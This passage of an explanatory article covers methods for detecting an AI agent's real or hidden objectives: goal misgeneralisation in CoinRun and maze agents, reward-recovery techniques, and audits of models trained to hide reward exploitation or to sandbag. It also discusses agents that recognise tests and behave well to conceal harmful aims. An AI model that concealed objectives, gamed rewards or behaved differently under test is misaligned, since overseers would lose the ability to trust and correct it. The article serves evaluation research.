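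Withholding the stated goal removes that influence, but the annotator then defaults to the goals that agents usually have in such environments. GPT-4 did this when it described a search-and-rescue engineer as going after rubble that the engineer was ignoring. In a maze, the default guess is that an agent collects keys to open chests. If the run comes from a level where the stated goal and the agent's actual objective lead to the same moves, the log contains no evidence against that guess, whether or not the annotator is given the stated goal.

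### How an agent learns the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent in levels with twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so an agent that took every key it could find also opened about as many chests as possible. They then moved the agent to levels with twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

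This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The training reward was correct, since the agent received it only for chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across keys more often than it earned rewards, and because keys reliably led to rewards in training. A proxy is a goal like this one, which correlates with the intended goal in training but not everywhere.

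A well-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. An annotator that read every training run could have written "it is going for the coin" each time without finding any evidence against it.

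Moving the coin showed that the coin was not the agent's goal, but the agent might have been running to the wall or to the right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two goals by letting the agent pass through the wall.

| If the agent is after | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall made passable |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | It goes to the coin | It goes to the coin |
| The wall | It runs to the end | It stops at the wall |
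| The right-hand side | It runs to the end | It runs through the wall |

The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, and the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. Someone who had looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. Evidence from inside a network can therefore point to a different goal from the one that governs the agent's actions.

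Sometimes the training goal itself is ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. "It wants the yellow line" accurately describes every training run, but nobody could have used that description to predict which object the agent would choose.

When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to learn to go for the coin. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese that was placed randomly within a region near one corner, it kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. Variety in training levels helps only if it separates the intended goal from the proxy, and the same is true of variety in the logs an evaluator collects.

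### A different aim or a lack of skill

An agent that fails a task may be pursuing something else, or it may be bad at the task. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of explanation account for a run τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

p_agt treats the run as the pursuit of some goal and averages over every possible reward R. p_dev treats the run as the output of a fixed rule d that has no goal. The η terms are the prior probabilities of each reward and each rule. An agent that earns little reward in a new environment is probably pursuing the wrong goal competently if p_agt is higher than p_dev.

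Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a policy was pursuing a goal in a small grid where the goal could be any open square. One policy walked reliably to the place where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. The grid was small enough to list every possible goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments the calculation quickly becomes impractical and a sensible prior is hard to define.

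An evaluator who can run the agent can use simpler checks. Arghal and colleagues found that their language-model agent chose worse moves as the grids got larger and had more walls, as an agent lacking skill would. They also reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes made no significant difference, so the agent probably had no general preference for one direction. A mirrored level would be a natural test for an agent like the one in CoinRun.

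An agent with a goal other than the stated one should consistently err in the same direction, even in easy levels. After the locked door was removed, most of the agent's non-optimal moves were towards the useless key, but in an open grid about half of all random moves might also bring it closer to the key. The layout with two equally short routes is a better test, because an agent indifferent to the key would take the route with the key about half the time. This agent took it more often.

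Whether the agent values keys or is merely distracted by them may not matter much for predicting its behaviour. It matters more for fixing the problem, because a clearer description of the task might help an agent that misjudges what keys are for, but not one that values them.

### Incentives that nobody intended

Training can also reward something that the developers never meant to encourage. Chen and colleagues built Obj-Disco to find such incentives in the training of language models. It needs a series of saved versions of the model and the scores that the training reward gives to their responses. It then builds a list of objectives in plain language whose combined scores approximate the reward:

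r(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y))

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, r₁ to r_k are the scores for each objective on the list, and C is a simple function that combines them, such as a weighted sum. Obj-Disco adds objectives one at a time:

1. It finds the prompts where the current list explains the reward worst.
2. A language model reads the responses that successive versions gave to those prompts and names the main trend, knowing which objectives are already on the list.
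3. Of the trends suggested, Obj-Disco picks the one that most reduces the remaining error.
4. Other language models check that the description is clear enough to score responses by, and the program checks that the scores change in a regular way over training. An objective that fails either check is left off.

Chen and colleagues applied this to a model trained on dialogue with a public reward model for helpfulness. In a typical trial, Obj-Disco listed more specific practical advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27), and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08).

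They ran 34 trials and had a language model judge whether each list included a misaligned objective.

| Method | Trials that reported a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Choosing from 15 preset objectives | 44.1% |
| Choosing from 3 preset objectives | 23.5% |
| Proposing many objectives at once, then filtering | 20.6% |
| Asking once about a random sample | 0% |
| Asking once about a smaller sample | 5.9% |

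In a typical trial, the methods that queried the language model only once returned qualities such as accuracy, clarity and coherence. These answers were reasonable because helpfulness accounted for most of the change. A small incentive is easy to miss in a random sample because the larger trends appear throughout it. Obj-Disco accounts for those trends first, then examines the responses they don't explain.

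Obj-Disco still reported nothing misaligned in about two trials in five, and it beat the list of 15 presets by only five trials. The intermediate versions seem to have helped. In a smaller comparison, Obj-Disco found the critical misaligned behaviour in three trials out of four, but in only one out of four when it was given just the first and last versions.

Other evidence suggests that the early versions matter most. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, estimated how models weigh being informative against being kind. They told a model how many stars a speaker would privately give a friend's cake and had it choose what the speaker would say. They then fitted a formula from research on human politeness:

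U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre

The three terms represent informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have a certain balance of the two. The ω values are their weights. A model that often calls a one-star cake amazing will tend to get a high weight on making the listener feel good. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. The method can measure only the three aims in the formula, so it would not discover an aim that nobody had thought of.

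Obj-Disco has a different limitation, because it looks for what training rewarded, and an agent may learn something else. The maze agent was rewarded only for opening chests. "Open more chests" would explain that reward completely, leaving no error, so the method would have no basis for adding "collect more keys", even if that trend was obvious in the runs.

### Recovering a training reward from responses

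Evaluators outside a company rarely have its reward scores. Several groups have tried to recover the reward from a model's responses by inverse reinforcement learning. In the clearest version, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model after reinforcement learning with the same model before it. If training balanced the reward against staying close to the original model, then, on a suitable scale,

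R(x, τ) = log[π_E(τ | x) / π_0(τ | x)] + log Z(x)

where π_E and π_0 are the probabilities of response τ to prompt x after and before training, and Z depends only on the prompt. If training made one response four times as likely and left another unchanged, the reward for the first is higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

The method avoids calculating these probabilities by mixing one response from the trained model with four from the original and training a network to score the trained model's response highest. Beigi and colleagues tested this with five known reward models. The recovered rewards matched the true ones on which of two responses was better 83.8% to 87.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. New models trained on the recovered rewards were nearly as good as those trained on the true rewards, winning 45.8% to 49.2% of direct comparisons.

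The formula measures only what training changed, so an objective that the model already had, and that training didn't change, contributes nothing to the recovered reward.

To find out what the reward favours, which can't be read from a number for each response, Beigi and colleagues break the network's activations into features and look for those that are unusually strong in examples of reward hacking. In a model with a bias towards long answers, they found 22 such features, covering habits such as padding and restating the same point. This step needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the kind of hacking in question, so someone must already suspect the problem.

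In an earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language and then tried to recover the reward. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. When the smaller model's original training had gone badly, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing on a balanced test.

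Eight of the rewards recovered for the smaller model performed similarly, but some mainly punished toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as useful because it gives developers several plausible versions to choose from, but an evaluator still can't tell which one the model has. The method also learned by contrasting toxic text with non-toxic text, so it was unlikely to find any aim other than the one the researchers had trained into the model.

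Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep track of this ambiguity instead of choosing a single reward. They give each feature of a response a weight and start with a wide range of possible weights. The chance that a response o⁺ from the trained model is better than a response o⁻ from the original is

P(o⁺ ≻ o⁻ | θ) = σ(αθᵀΔφ)

where θ is the list of weights, Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features, α is a fixed scale and σ turns the result into a probability. Each batch of responses should narrow the range of plausible weights. If the range widens, the batches may conflict.

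The range of plausible weights also helps show when not to trust the result. If all plausible weights give two responses nearly equal scores, the responses may be about equally good. If different weights rank the responses differently, the evidence doesn't cover that kind of text. Bou and colleagues test this by adding irrelevant keywords, which should increase the uncertainty of a sound reward. If the uncertainty falls instead, the reward has learned a shortcut. A narrow range can still be wrong, because it covers only rewards that the chosen features can express.

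### Objectives planted on purpose

None of these tests shows whether an investigator could find an objective that a model conceals. To test this, researchers plant an objective and see whether someone who doesn't know it can discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward and to hide that it did so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, but the teams used tools for reading the network as well as prompts, so their success does not show what behaviour alone would have revealed. In another auditing exercise, with models that deliberately underperform, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

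People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and created 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half the models learned their behaviour from examples and half from documents describing it. Further training made the models less likely to confess.

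The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| Available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
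| Chat and many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from a general safety audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Chatting was enough to reveal behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, but it worked badly for behaviours with a narrow trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, so an annotator could not have found the behaviour in logs from other users. The investigator rarely discovered it by chatting, and no tool that read the network's internals helped. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, however, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed part of its training data, and the investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of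 16 on two versions of the model.

Tools that read or changed a model's activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the same tools made the investigator slightly worse.

Sometimes the investigator had good evidence and still gave the wrong answer. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries from the safety audit described this directly, but the investigator reported sycophancy, a familiar concern about chatbots. When given those summaries, the investigator also spent time testing for self-preservation, which it almost never considered without them. An annotator's prior can therefore bias it towards familiar kinds of misbehaviour as well as towards ordinary goals.

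Sheshadri and colleagues warn that models with one narrow planted behaviour may be easier to audit than models whose problems arise gradually in training. But investigators stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available and might do better with the same tools.

### Actions that depart from a request

An agent can also depart from its stated goal because it misunderstood the request. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and it sends him $30 instead, it may have no hidden aim at all. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built ProvenanceGuard to catch such actions before the agent carries them out. It looks for evidence in the request, the tools' documentation and the earlier steps, and makes three checks:

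- The chosen tool should help with some part of the request, which sending money to Daniel does not.
- The details should come from the available information, so an agent asked for $30 should not enter $300.
- The request should leave only one reasonable action. "Handle it" could mean paying a bill or rejecting it, so the agent should ask.

For the last check, a language model works out the possible actions without seeing which one the agent chose, so that it can't simply rationalise the choice.

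ProvenanceGuard was tested against a single prompt that asked a judge whether the action was misaligned. On one benchmark, ProvenanceGuard missed an average of 2.1% of misaligned runs, while the single prompt missed 44.3%. On another, the averages were 18.7% and 32.4%, and ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful runs (13.0% compared with 31.2%).

The first check in the test was less strict. It relies on the agent's plan for each step, but the recorded runs did not contain plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them afterwards. Because GPT-5 could see the actions, some of these plans may have been rationalisations that made an action look better supported than it was.

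ProvenanceGuard would probably miss the key-collector. Picking up a key is a sensible step towards opening a chest, so each pickup would look justified on its own. The evidence of a different objective is in the pattern of the agent's choices over many steps, especially the chests it walks past.

### Asking with and without the stated goal

An evaluator can find out how much an annotator relies on the agent's instructions by asking for the goal once with them and once without. Suppose the annotator gives "collect keys" a prior probability of 2% if it knows that the stated goal is to open chests, and 30% if it doesn't. Suppose also that logs from levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are 1.2 times as likely under the key goal as under the chest goal, and logs from levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are 60 times as likely. An ideal annotator would give these probabilities for the key goal:

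| | No log | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the stated goal | 2% | 2.4% | 55% |
| Without the stated goal | 30% | 34% | 96% |

The column with no log is also worth collecting. With the stated goal and the uninformative log, the annotator would be nearly 98% confident that the agent is after chests, but it was already 98% confident before reading the log, so its answer reflects the instructions. Agreement between the two rows is encouraging only if the log changed the annotator's confidence in both, because the annotator might guess the stated goal by default.

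The full procedure has five steps:

1. **Prepare the logs.** Deleting the instructions is not enough, since the agent's written reasoning often repeats them. *AgentBrew* (2026) removes all the reasoning before a language model infers what a run accomplished, and keeps only the tool calls and their results. An evaluator should have the reasoning read separately, because it may mention an aim that the actions don't show.
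2. **Allow for a different goal.** The annotator's prompt should state that the real goal may not be the stated one. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) uses similar wording for a human's unstated goals, but its prompt also requires the answer to include every goal that the human did specify. A prompt for checking an agent has to allow the answer that it isn't pursuing the stated goal at all.
3. **List the rivals.** Good candidates include anything that regularly accompanied success in training, such as the right-hand end of a level, and anything useful on the way, such as a key. The list should also include the stated goal pursued badly, a misunderstanding of the request and no goal at all.
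4. **Find where they disagree.** The annotator predicts what the agent would do under each candidate in a range of situations. The evaluator looks for existing logs of the situations where the predictions differ most.
5. **Intervene.** If there are no such logs, the evaluator creates the situation and runs the agent, changing one thing at a time. The predictions should be on record before the run starts.

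One way to test whether an agent is pursuing its stated goal is to change that goal and see whether its actions change. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) does this by changing an agent's task while keeping its surroundings and history the same. Suppose the history suggests that the agent is about to put a book on the shelf, but its new task is to put the book on the desk. If it still heads for the shelf, it is following the context instead of its instructions. The paper finds that agents' actions can become less dependent on the task during training, even when every training example fully describes the task.

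### When the agent suspects a test

Interventions are informative only if the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The CoinRun agent had no concept of being tested, but a capable language model may recognise an artificial situation. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals could behave as its developers want when doing so serves its own goals. Language models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. A model that writes this may not act on it, but an evaluator can't assume that the suspicion has no effect on its behaviour.

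Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has a harmful objective, and a test would expose that objective 90% of the time if the agent behaved naturally. If the agent passes, the probability of a harmful objective falls to about 1.1%. Now suppose that an agent with such an objective would recognise 95% of tests and behave perfectly in them. Passing would then lower the probability only to about 9.6%. A failed test would still be strong evidence of a harmful objective, because an agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to hide one.

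Logs of ordinary use are less likely to have this problem, since the agent had less reason to think it was being tested. But in ordinary situations, rival objectives also tend to lead to the same actions. Evaluators can search many such logs for the rare cases where the objectives conflict, then build tests that resemble those cases as closely as possible.
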